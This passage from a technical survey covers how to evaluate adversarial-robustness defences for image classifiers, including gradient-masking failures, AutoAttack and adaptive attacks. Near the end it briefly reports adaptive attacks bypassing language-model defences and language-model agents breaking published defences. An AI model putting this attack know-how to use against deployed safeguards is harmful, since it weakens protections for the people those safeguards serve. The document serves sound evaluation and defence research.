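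Carlini attributes this anomaly to the experimental design. DeepSec made its adversarial examples on undefended networks, then tested them on defended ones. A larger change that fools one network may not fool another, so success can fall as the budget grows even if the attack code is correct. The figures therefore measure how well examples transfer between networks. Most of the defences that DeepSec called "more or less" effective had no robustness against the best attacks of the time.

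A many-step attack can also appear weaker than a single-step one because their success rates were calculated over different numbers of examples. Against one defence, DeepSec reported 39% success for LLC, a single-step attack aimed at the least likely class, and 16.3% for ILLC, its many-step version. But the 39% covered only the 134 examples that had fooled the undefended network, while the 16.3% covered all 1,000. LLC therefore succeeded on about 52 examples and ILLC on 163.

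A DeepSec author replied on the project's code page, in the thread *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019). He pointed out that the paper said at the start of its second section that its attackers did not know about the defences, and that nobody can prove that an attack designed for a particular defence is the best possible. Carlini answered that the abstract and conclusions should then have mentioned this restriction, because a conference speaker had already quoted the paper as evidence that defences work against attackers with full access.

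The author is right that an attacker who doesn't know the defence is a legitimate threat model, provided readers know it is the one being tested. But this does not explain the low FGSM and PGD figures, which came from attacks on undefended networks and which the reply did not address. The project page's one update note mentions only restructured code, and Ecosyste.ms' *DEEPSEC* entry dates the last change to May 2019.

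### SABRE and its three masked gradients

SABRE is a defence that filters noise out of an input before classifying it. Its paper appeared at a leading security conference in 2024, five years after the guidelines. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found that its published results failed three of the tests above. SABRE kept about 92.66% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, where an attack can turn every image grey. PGD with 100 steps was less successful than an attack with one step. On spoken commands, accuracy was 83.57% without an attack but 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD.

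SABRE's reply was that the grey-image limit is sound in theory but does not guarantee that an attack will find such images. That is true, but it means the 92.66% measured the attack's failures and not the model's robustness. The reply attributed the rise in accuracy on spoken commands to the defense, which filters noisier inputs more strongly and so also removes noise that was there before the attack. This may be what happened, but an attacker can leave an input alone if the model already gets it wrong, so the worst-case accuracy can't be higher than the accuracy without an attack.

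The cause was one line in the evaluation code. It applied BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which runs a component normally but treats its slope as 1 when calculating gradients. BPDA is a standard fix for components without a useful gradient, but SABRE's filter already had a useful gradient, and BPDA replaced it with a much worse estimate. Without that line, accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 fell below 5% with seven attack steps and to 0% with 100. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 also fell to 0%.

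The authors then added a rounding step. They wanted it to have a usable slope, but their formula simplifies to

$$\text{output} = \text{round}(x) - e\,x$$

for a small constant e, so its slope is −e almost everywhere. PGD under ℓ∞ uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moved every pixel by a full step in the wrong direction. This time BPDA was the right repair, and it raised the attack's success to 100% on a CIFAR-10 network that Carlini had trained with the authors' code. On MNIST, where the new step rounded pixels to 0 or 1, success reached only 21%. Some of that robustness is probably real, because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white and a change of 0.3 cannot push them past the midpoint. But earlier work had reported 13% for rounding alone, so SABRE seems to have added nothing to it.

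A third version of the code rounded the filter's inputs to eight levels. This made the gradient exactly zero, and the defence appeared to keep 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Carlini switched the rounding off while creating the adversarial examples and back on while testing them, and accuracy fell to 0%.

### Six indicators of failure

The sanity tests show that something is wrong, but finding the cause can take hours of reading code. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor and colleagues define six measurements, each linked to a fault and a way to fix it.

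An attack can fail because the gradients it needs are unavailable. To check for this, the evaluator computes the gradient for a few images before starting the attack. If it is zero or the calculation returns an error, part of the model has no usable gradient, which BPDA can fix. If the softmax is causing numerical problems, as in defensive distillation, the attack can use the raw scores instead.

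**Unstable predictions.** The loss may be so bumpy, or so random, that its gradient tells the attack nothing about nearby points. The evaluator computes the loss $L_0$ at the image and the losses $L_1$ to $L_s$ at s random points very close to it, and averages the relative differences:

$$V = \min\Big(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\Big|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\Big|,\; 1\Big)$$

Pintor and colleagues sample 100 points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 of the image and flag the image if V is at least 10%. If the loss is 0.50 at the image and differs from that by 0.08 on average at the nearby points, V is 0.08/0.50, or 16%, so the image is flagged. The fix is to average over many random draws or nearby points, a method called expectation over transformation.

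In a **silent success**, the attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later point that the model classifies correctly. As described earlier, the PGD code in four popular libraries has this problem. Keeping the best point found so far, as AttackBench does, fixes it.

**Incomplete optimisation** means that the attack was still improving when it stopped. The evaluator records the best loss found up to each step and computes the share of the total improvement that came in the last ten steps. A share above 1% triggers the indicator. For example, if the best loss improved by 1.50 over the whole run and by 0.03 in the last ten steps, the share is 2%. The usual fix is to use more steps or larger ones. An attack with only ten steps always triggers this indicator, because the last ten steps are the whole run.

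Some evaluators attack a simplified copy of the model, such as one without its image compression. The **transfer failure** indicator flags an example that fools the copy but not the real model. The evaluator then needs a loss or a copy that includes every part of the defence.

**Unreachable misclassification** means that the attack fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image, usually because it is stuck where the loss is flat. Checking for it applies Carlini and colleagues' unlimited-budget test to individual images. A different loss may help, but Pintor and colleagues have no automatic fix.

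They recommend checking the gradients and the stability of the loss on about ten images before spending time on a full attack, and leaving the unlimited attack until last. The table shows their results from applying the indicators to seven published defences, using 100 test images for each.

| Defence | Faults in the original attack | Robust accuracy, original attack | Robust accuracy after repairs |
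|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unreachable misclassification | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, a network with a very bumpy loss | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unreachable misclassification | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | Incomplete optimisation, unreachable misclassification | 48% | 0% |
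| Detector from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* | Incomplete optimisation, unreachable misclassification | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection, which adds a "reject" class | Incomplete optimisation, unreachable misclassification | 75% | 3% |

Pintor and colleagues repaired the attack on the ensemble just by raising the number of steps from 10 to 100. For k-Winners-Take-All they averaged over 2,000 nearby points, returned the best point and added steps, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the 58-point drop. Silent successes affected 23% of that network's images. If the 67% counts those images as robust, returning the best point would alone have lowered it to 44%. The same subtraction doesn't work for random input transformations, where silent successes affected 33% of the images but only 32% counted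 as robust. This may be because that model's predictions change from one run to the next.

APGD was not a safe substitute for these checks, because its results depended on the loss. Accuracy under attack on the distilled network was 99% with cross-entropy and 0% with the DLR loss, while on the detector it was 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with the DLR loss.

Pintor and colleagues triggered no indicators when they ran PGD on an ordinary network and on an adversarially trained one, which had robust accuracies of 0% and 48%. This is some evidence that the indicators don't raise false alarms, though it comes from only two models. They also ran APGD on six newer defences, five from RobustBench or its sources and one from its authors' own code. The unlimited attack failed on at least some images for all six defences, and on two to five images out of ten for five of them.

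Pintor and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that all six evaluations are unreliable. An unlimited attack may get stuck far from the original image, in a region that an attack limited to 8/255 never enters. Its failure proves that the attack can miss adversarial examples, but not that it missed any within that limit. The failure is still a good reason to try another loss on those images before trusting the reported accuracy.

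### Planting an adversarial example

Every test so far looks for signs of trouble in an ordinary attack. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead alter the model so that a permitted adversarial example certainly exists, and then check whether the attack finds one. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw random points well inside the budget, and one or more points at a distance of exactly ε.
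2. Run all of them, and the original image, through every layer of the defended network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes. It must put the original and the inner points in one class and the points at distance ε in the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its scores have about the same range as the original network's.
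5. Run the original attack, with the same settings, on this modified network.

The points at distance ε are adversarial examples by construction, so an attack that finds none has failed. Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to succeed on at least 95% of images. The test leaves most of the network unchanged, so if the defence masks gradients in its earlier layers, the attack will face the same masking in the test.

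They applied the test to thirteen published defences whose original evaluations had all overestimated robustness. It flagged eleven, including two that nobody had broken before. The first of these two, by Sarkar and colleagues, had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but the attack used in its evaluation found the planted example for only 4% of images. The evaluation code had kept updating the network's batch-normalisation statistics, which rescale values inside the network, during the attack. With the statistics frozen and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack found every planted example and cut robust accuracy to 1% or less.

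The second, by Yang and colleagues, adds a detector that rejects suspicious images. An attack has to fool the classifier and get past the detector, so Zimmermann and colleagues use two versions of the test. In the regular version, the attack has to find planted examples that the detector accepts. But an attack that ignores the detector could pass this version by luck if the detector rarely rejects anything near the image. In the inverted version, the attack has to find planted examples that the detector rejects. Only an attack that takes the detector into account can be expected to pass both. The original attack scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. A new attack, which also made the altered image's internal activations resemble those of an unaltered image, scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

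The two flawed evaluations that passed show what the test can miss. For a defence by Sen and colleagues, the attack moved images away from the model's predicted class instead of the correct one, so it could correct the model's mistake if the model was already wrong. The planted-example test can't reveal this because the modified network always classifies the original image correctly. For a defence by Zhang and Wang, the test was too easy, since random guessing found a planted example for more than 75% of images.

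The evaluator can make the test harder by adding inner points or by moving the class boundary closer to the planted points, which leaves fewer nearby points that count as adversarial. Adding planted points makes it easier. On a defence by Mustafa and colleagues, moving the boundary closer separated strong attacks from weak ones. PGD and APGD, which had left robust accuracies of 32.32% and 8.16%, scored lower as the boundary moved, while FAB, which had left 0.71%, still found every planted example.

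Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack passes. They then recommend comparing the attack's score with the score from random guessing that uses about the same number of queries. This comparison matters more than the attack's score alone, since many attacks will pass once the test is easy enough. They ask for a "substantially" higher score than random guessing but set no threshold, so an evaluator should publish both scores.

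An attack that fails the test can still find enough adversarial examples to discredit a defence, although a better attack might find more. Four of the improved attacks that broke these thirteen defences also failed the test. Some attacks need changes before they can be tested. The DLR loss, for example, uses the third-highest score, but the modified network has only two classes.

### Two checks on measured distances

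Liang and colleagues describe two ways to check the distances that a minimum-norm attack reports. They used both to test their solver, PWCF, on the ℓ1.5 and ℓ8 norms, for which they had no other attack to compare it with.

For any given change, the ℓp distance gets smaller or stays the same as p grows. If one pixel changes by 0.3 and another by 0.4, the ℓ1.5, ℓ2 and ℓ8 distances are 0.56, 0.50 and 0.40. Robustness radii must follow the same order, because the change that sets the ℓ1.5 radius has an ℓ2 distance no larger than that radius, and the ℓ2 radius is at most that distance. PWCF's radii were in the right order for all 60 CIFAR-10 images that Liang and colleagues tested.

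If an attack reports an ℓ2 radius of 0.9 and an ℓ1.5 radius of 0.7 for the same image, the ℓ2 search has failed. The evaluator can correct the result by using the example from the ℓ1.5 search, whose ℓ2 distance is at most 0.7. But comparing the radii detects only large errors. A change spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ1.5 distance 3.8 times its ℓ2 distance, so an ℓ2 radius could be more than three times too large and still be smaller than the ℓ1.5 radius.

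The other check uses a fixed-budget attack. If the measured radii are correct, accuracy should be 100% when each image's budget is 0.8 times its radius and, under a perfect attack, 0% when it is 1.2 times. Liang and colleagues set a separate budget for each image and ran PWCF again:

| Distance | Accuracy at 0.8 times the radius | Accuracy at 1.2 times the radius |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | 100% | 0% |
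| ℓ1.5 | 98.33% | 13% |
| ℓ8 | 93.33% | 1% |

The two columns show different faults. With 60 images, 98.33% means that the attack succeeded on one image at 0.8 times its ℓ1.5 radius, so that radius was at least 25% too large. Under ℓ8, this happened on four images. If an image survives at 1.2 times its radius, the fixed-budget attack has failed, because the minimum-norm run had already found an adversarial example within that budget. Under ℓ1.5, there were about eight such images. Liang and colleagues call the quality of both sets of solutions reasonable. That seems fair for the radii, but an ℓ1.5 evaluation that used only the fixed-budget form would have overstated robust accuracy by 13 points at those budgets.

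Both runs used the same solver, so they could fail in the same way. If gradient masking makes every measured radius three times too large, the fixed-budget run may still find no adversarial examples at 0.8 times the measured radius and succeed at 1.2 times, just as it would if the radius were correct. Agreement between the runs is more informative when the second attack uses a different method, preferably one that does not use gradients.

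### What can remain hidden after every test passes

A network might misclassify one image only in a tiny pocket of the permitted set, with no slope in the loss leading towards it. PGD would converge smoothly to a correctly classified point elsewhere and trigger none of the indicators. It would still find the planted example, because the gradients around that example are useful. Success would still grow with ε and reach 100% with no limit on the perturbation, because larger changes fool the network in ordinary ways. Minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks would both miss the pocket and agree on a radius that is too large. If the pocket fills a billionth of the permitted set, 300,000 random samples have a 0.03% chance of hitting it.

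More often, an attack misses examples because nobody adapted it to the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes new attacks on thirteen defences, each based on a study of the defence's paper and code. According to Pintor and colleagues, all thirteen defences appeared after the 2019 guidelines, with evaluations that overestimated their robustness.

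## Stronger attacks to compare against

An attack that passes every test can still miss adversarial examples. To estimate how many, an evaluator can run a slower and stronger attack on the images where the first one failed. If the fast attack leaves robust accuracy at 55% and the stronger one lowers it to 52%, the fast attack missed adversarial examples for at least 3% of the test images. It may have missed more, because the stronger attack can fail too.

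### The four parts of AutoAttack

The usual reference is AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It has no settings to tune, and it succeeds on an image if any of the four attacks fools the model. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

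The first part is APGD with the cross-entropy loss, run once for 100 iterations. APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, enough to move a pixel across its whole permitted range, and decides at fixed checkpoints whether to halve it. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so a long period of exploration comes before the fine adjustments. APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

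- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

Between steps 22 and 41, for example, at least 15 of the 19 steps have to raise the loss. The second condition catches cycles, in which the loss climbs for several steps, drops, and climbs again without passing its earlier peak. After each halving of the step size, APGD returns to the best point it has found. It also uses momentum, so each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move.

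Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 to 37 networks, depending on the loss. But average robust accuracy under APGD was only 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than under the most consistent PGD version, so a large part of APGD's value is that its step size doesn't need tuning. PGD did better mainly on networks with gradient masking, where a fixed step of 2ε worked best.

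The second part is APGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss. As described earlier, DLR divides the margin by a difference between scores, so multiplying every score by the same number does not change the loss. The targeted version pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class $t$:

$$L = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is the k-th highest score. With only the third-highest score in the denominator, the loss would stay at −1 whenever the right class was first and the target third, and the attack would have no gradient to follow. Averaging the third and fourth scores avoids this.

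Very large scores can weaken an attack that uses the cross-entropy loss. In one CIFAR-10 network, the scores were so large that the computer rounded the cross-entropy gradient to zero for almost every pixel value. APGD with cross-entropy only lowered accuracy from 81.30% to 79.67%. With the targeted DLR loss, accuracy fell to 41.16%.

AutoAttack runs its targeted attack once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. On data other than MNIST, this attack was stronger than the untargeted DLR attack in 35 of 36 comparisons, once by 12.5 points. Part of that advantage may come from extra computation, since nine targets take 900 iterations and the untargeted attack used 500 (five starts of 100).

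The third part of AutoAttack, FAB, is the minimum-norm attack that treats the class boundary as flat at each step. Its untargeted version needs the gradient of every class score at every iteration, which takes too much computation when there are hundreds of classes. AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted version, which considers only the boundary between the correct class and one target class, and again runs it for nine targets.

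The fourth part, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps those that improve its loss. On CIFAR-10 it is usually the weakest of the four, but masked gradients cannot mislead it.

The table gives the robust accuracy of five networks under each part, from Croce and Hein's results.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
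|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, a defence by Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, a defence by Chan and colleagues | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| CIFAR-10, k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| MNIST, adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

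Using all four attacks instead of just the best one lowers the figure by only 0.24 points on the first network. On the second, an evaluator who used only cross-entropy would have been off by 89 points. The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable of the four, never more than 12 points behind the best on any network.

Square Attack was the strongest component attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks. The gradient attacks therefore missed adversarial examples on most of these networks, including the adversarially trained one.

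Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with deterministic outputs. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, it was 0.03 points higher than in the original evaluation, which had used 180 restarts of a PGD variant with 200 iterations each. Some of the original evaluations used only part of the test set, which might explain a gap of a point or two but not one of 30.

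### How RobustBench uses it

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, made AutoAttack the standard test for their public ranking, and RobustBench still uses it. To keep a standard test reliable, the ranking accepts only models that meet three conditions:

- Their gradients are not zero almost everywhere.
- They always give the same output for the same input.
- They do not run an optimisation of their own while classifying an image.

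AutoAttack also warns the user when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved. Croce and colleagues added this warning because of the k-Winners-Take-All network, where Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 additional points. When they gave Square Attack 30 random starts instead of one, the network's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. But a defence that defeats all four of AutoAttack's attacks will not trigger the warning, because Square Attack fails along with the others.

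The ranking shows each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy found with any known attack, and its maintainers invite people to submit better attacks. For the three models that led the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ ranking in 2021, adding another attack lowered the measured accuracy by 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points. On adversarially trained networks like these, similar attacks would probably succeed on few inputs that AutoAttack misses.

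### What a different solver adds

Liang and colleagues tested whether a different kind of solver finds examples that APGD misses. They ran APGD and their own general-purpose constrained solver, PWCF, on defended networks, using both the cross-entropy and margin losses. The table gives robust accuracy after combining the successes from both losses.

| Data, distance and ε | APGD | PWCF | Both together |
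|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 80.92% | 80.87% | 80.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 0.03 | 67.33% | 68.17% | 67.26% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ2, 4.7 | 40.86% | 40.60% | 40.46% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞, 0.016 | 45.20% | 47.72% | 45.12% |

In the first row, each solver found some examples that the other missed, but the combined figure is only 0.10 points below PWCF's and 0.15 points below APGD's, or 10 and 15 images out of 10,000.

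Even this small gain may come only from PWCF's tolerance, which is usually 0.01 and would allow an ℓ2 change of 0.51 when the budget is 0.5. This network's accuracy fell from 94.61% without an attack to about 81% at ε = 0.5, an average of 0.27 points for each 0.01 of budget. This extra 0.01 could therefore account for all 15 extra images. Measuring the ℓ2 change to each of those images would show whether it exceeds 0.5.

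Adding a second loss can help more than adding a second solver. On ImageNet-100 under ℓ2, APGD left a robust accuracy of 42.44% with cross-entropy, 44.06% with the margin loss, and 40.86% with both. Adding the margin loss to cross-entropy lowered robust accuracy by 1.6 points, and adding PWCF lowered it by another 0.4. PWCF is much slower than APGD, so a second loss is the better first addition.

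Liang and colleagues attribute the attacks' differing success to the shapes of the changes, which they measure by dividing a change's ℓ1 length by its ℓ2 length. This ratio is 1 if only one value changed, and about 55 if all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changed equally. Because ε is often much larger than an image's robustness radius, many different changes can fool the model, and each combination of solver and loss tends to find changes of a certain shape.

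A shorter paper by Liang, Liang and colleagues, *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, concludes that a reliable evaluation should include as many solvers as possible. It adds that there may be infinitely many solution patterns, in which case nobody could measure robust accuracy faithfully.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Liang and colleagues compared the shapes of the changes on an undefended network, where every attack succeeded on every image. Two differently shaped changes that fool the model on the same image count as only one success. Adding a second solver raises the count only when it succeeds where the first fails, which was rare in their own results. Using different solvers is most valuable against unusual defences, such as the one by Pang and colleagues, where one attack left 89% accuracy and another left none.

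### Ensembles with a fixed query budget

AutoAttack tests one ε at a time and does not let users trade accuracy for speed. *Adversarial Frontiers*, by Scionis and colleagues, addresses both limits with ensembles of minimum-norm attacks. The distances these attacks find give the whole robustness curve, and users can choose a query budget of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 forward and backward passes per image.

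The pool contains seven attacks, including FMN, DDN, ALMA and a new minimum-norm version of APGD. Each can run for up to 500 steps, or 1,000 passes. Most can start from five random points, and all can target each of the nine most likely wrong classes. Scionis and colleagues ran the pool on 17 defended CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, using 1,000 images for each combination of model and distance measure. They recorded the shortest distance found after every ten passes, so they could calculate without rerunning the attacks what any division of the budget would have achieved.

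They divide the budget with a greedy algorithm:

1. Start with no queries for any attack.
2. For each attack, consider raising its allowance to a higher multiple of 100 passes, up to 1,000.
3. Calculate how much each increase would improve the ensemble's average optimality index, and divide the improvement by the number of added passes.
4. Make the increase with the highest ratio, and repeat until the budget runs out or nothing improves the index.

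Suppose 100 passes of attack A would raise the index from 0 to 0.80, and 100 passes of attack B would raise it to 0.78. The algorithm chooses A. If another 100 passes of A would then add only 0.03, while 100 passes of B would add 0.10 because B does better on other images, the algorithm chooses B next. DDN was the best single ℓ2 attack in AttackBench, yet it gets no queries in any of the ℓ2 ensembles, presumably because the other attacks already do well on the same images. Because the algorithm is greedy, it may not find the best division of the budget.

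Scionis and colleagues then tested the ensembles on 13 models not used to build them. The table shows the number of these models on which each ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack, first on the optimality index for the whole robustness curve and then on robust accuracy at the standard ε. The last column gives the average robust accuracy under each ensemble relative to that under AutoAttack, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

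| Distance | Whole curve, 4,000 passes | Whole curve, 12,000 passes | Standard ε, 12,000 passes | Accuracy at standard ε, 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 9 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The ℓ2 result is the strongest. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 20.3%, the smallest ensemble to 16.8% and the largest to 15.5%. Under ℓ∞, the most widely used distance, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger at the standard ε. It also needs less computation there, averaging at most 6,691 passes per image on any of the 13 models, because it stops attacking an image once it has fooled the model.

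The whole-curve comparison may be a little unfair to AutoAttack. Since AutoAttack does not return shortest distances, Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. Under ℓ∞, the two methods' average indices differ by only about a third of a percentage point, so I would put more weight on the results at the standard ε.

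The index also measures each ensemble against the shortest distances found by the pool of attacks it was drawn from, and these may be longer than the true minimum. If every attack in the pool stops at a distance of 0.9 on an image whose robustness radius is 0.3, the pool still gets a perfect score on that image. The 12,000-pass ensembles averaged about 99% or more on the new models, so they nearly matched the full pool. Every attack in the pool uses gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that the pool can't faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, for such cases.

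### Rankings that change with ε

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models shifted by at least five places in the ranking across the range of budgets. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models shifted by at least two. Some of these shifts probably mean little, because at very large budgets every model's accuracy under attack is close to 0% and small differences decide the order.

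Other reversals are substantial. Under ℓ2, a CIFAR-10 model trained only on ℓ∞ attacks had 70.3% robust accuracy at the standard ε of 0.5, while a model trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together had 58.9%. At larger budgets, the model trained on all three had the higher robust accuracy. Such reversals seem to be rare under ℓ∞, however, where Scionis and colleagues observed only one.

They propose a way to rank models without choosing ε. For each image, they take the largest distance measured for any model and treat these distances as the results of an ideal model. A real model's score, the Defense Optimality Index, is the area under its robustness curve divided by the area under the ideal model's curve. Under ℓ2, the ℓ∞-trained model above scores 59.5% and the model trained on all three distances scores 60.4%, which reverses their order at ε = 0.5.

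The area under a robustness curve is an average distance, so the new ranking orders models by their average robustness radius, as far as the ensemble can measure it. This average covers large budgets as well as small ones, so a model that resists very large changes on a few images can outrank one that resists small changes on most images. The largest changes may also alter what the picture shows. Someone who knows which budgets an attacker could use should compare the curves over that range.

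The query tiers can save time when comparing a new defence with an established one. If the new model's curve after 4,000 passes is already below the old model's curve after 12,000, Scionis and colleagues reject the new model without using the rest of the query budget. More queries from the ensemble can only lower the new model's curve, so they will not reverse that result. A stronger attack on the old model still could, because the old model's curve is also only an upper bound.

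### When the attack has to fit the defence

A fixed suite of attacks can fail when a defence changes how the model reaches its answer. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* found in 2020 that testing with adaptive attacks was not enough if they were poorly designed. Nearly all of the thirteen defences it examined had been tested with adaptive attacks, but many papers had reused an attack built for an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

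The attacks that broke the thirteen defences were mostly simpler than those in the original papers. For each defence, the team hypothesised where it was weak and stayed as close as possible to ordinary gradient descent with a suitable loss. They included the whole defence in the attack where they could, and otherwise targeted the one or two components that mattered.

They also checked that the loss was consistent, meaning that a higher value always corresponds to a stronger attack. If the loss is inconsistent, even a perfect optimiser can reach the highest possible value without fooling the model, so more steps or restarts do not help.

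Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, describe a current example, a defence that gives each real class a "dummy" partner, so a ten-class model produces 20 scores. Training pushes the model to classify adversarial examples as the dummy partner of the correct class. After training, the model answers "cat" for any image it classifies as "dummy cat".

Suppose a picture of a cat has scores of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dummy cat and 1.5 for dog. An attack changes them to 0.5, 3.0 and 1.2. The ordinary margin loss rises from −0.5 to +2.5, which looks like a success, but the model still answers "cat". The attack needs a margin that counts both cat classes as correct:

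$$\max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i \;-\; \max(z_y,\; z_{y+K})$$

By this measure, the loss fell from −0.5 to −1.8, so the attack moved the picture further from an error. The evaluator must also convert dummy answers back to real ones before counting successes. Otherwise every picture classified as "dummy cat" would count as an error, and the model would look too weak instead of too strong.

DAWA attacks both scores at once. It adds two cross-entropy losses, one for the real class and one for its dummy partner, and gives more weight to whichever has the higher score. The weight on the real class is

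$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})}}$$

where c controls how sharply the weight shifts. One of the tested models did worst at a c of about 2. With that value, more than 99% of the weight in the cat example goes to the dummy class, because its score is 2.5 higher.

On the leading CIFAR-10 defence of this kind, AutoAttack left 58.61% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. DAWA left 32.01% with 100 steps, and 29.52% with 1,000 steps that included targeted attacks. On the five other models that Yu and colleagues tested, the longer version left robust accuracy 10 to 26 points lower than AutoAttack did. An attack with the same step sizes, momentum and score scaling as DAWA, but no term for the dummy class, left 65.14% on the first model, so the improvement does not come from a longer search.

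RobustBench's three conditions would not exclude a dummy-class model, because such a model can have useful gradients, give the same output every time and run no internal optimisation. An evaluator therefore has to read how the defence works before relying on a standard attack suite. For a dummy-class model, a simple first change to the evaluation is to replace each pair of scores with the higher one and run AutoAttack on the resulting ten classes.

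The same problem affects defences for language models. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, bypassed 12 recent defences with adaptive attacks. Success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

The 2020 paper concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could break published defences on their own. Their agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those with real research code. A stronger model broke 21% of the real ones, so some adaptive attacks can be automated. Language models have become much better at programming since these early 2025 results, which probably understate what current agents can do.

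### Choosing a reference for the time available

The number of passes AutoAttack needs depends mostly on how many images survive the attack. In experiments by Scionis and colleagues, it averaged about 200 passes per image on models with no robustness and 7,566 on a model with 77.1% robust accuracy, or roughly 9,800 for each surviving image. APGD with two losses and 100 iterations each takes about 400 passes per image, so the evaluator can run it on every image first.

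If AutoAttack is too slow to run on every image that survives APGD, a random sample of the survivors can give an estimate. Suppose APGD leaves 5,000 of 10,000 images correctly classified, and AutoAttack fools the model on 6 of 200 sampled survivors (3%). APGD then probably overstated robust accuracy by about 1.5 points compared with a full AutoAttack run, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 3.2 points. If AutoAttack fools the model on none of the 200, the difference is probably less than 0.75 points.

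With more time, the best choice depends on the threat model and the defence:

- **ℓ∞ at one standard ε.** AutoAttack on all survivors is the best-supported choice for an ordinary deterministic classifier, and its results are easy to compare with published ones.
- **ℓ1, ℓ2 or a whole robustness curve.** The 4,000-pass ensemble is a good start, and the evaluator can extend the same run to 12,000 passes if two models are close. Square Attack should be run as well, because the ensemble has no gradient-free attack.
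- **A distance without a projection formula.** PWCF is slow, but it can handle distances that AutoAttack cannot.
- **An unusual defence.** The time is better spent on an adaptive attack than on more restarts of a standard one.

In every case, the evaluator should combine the successes from all the attacks, including the fast one.

### A bound from the other side

Reference attacks cannot show how many vulnerable images they still miss, but formal verification can, because it can prove that no permitted change makes the model misclassify a given image. A verifier calculates an upper bound on the margin loss over the permitted set, rather than searching for the highest loss as an attack does. If that bound is below zero, the image is certainly robust. The share of images with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

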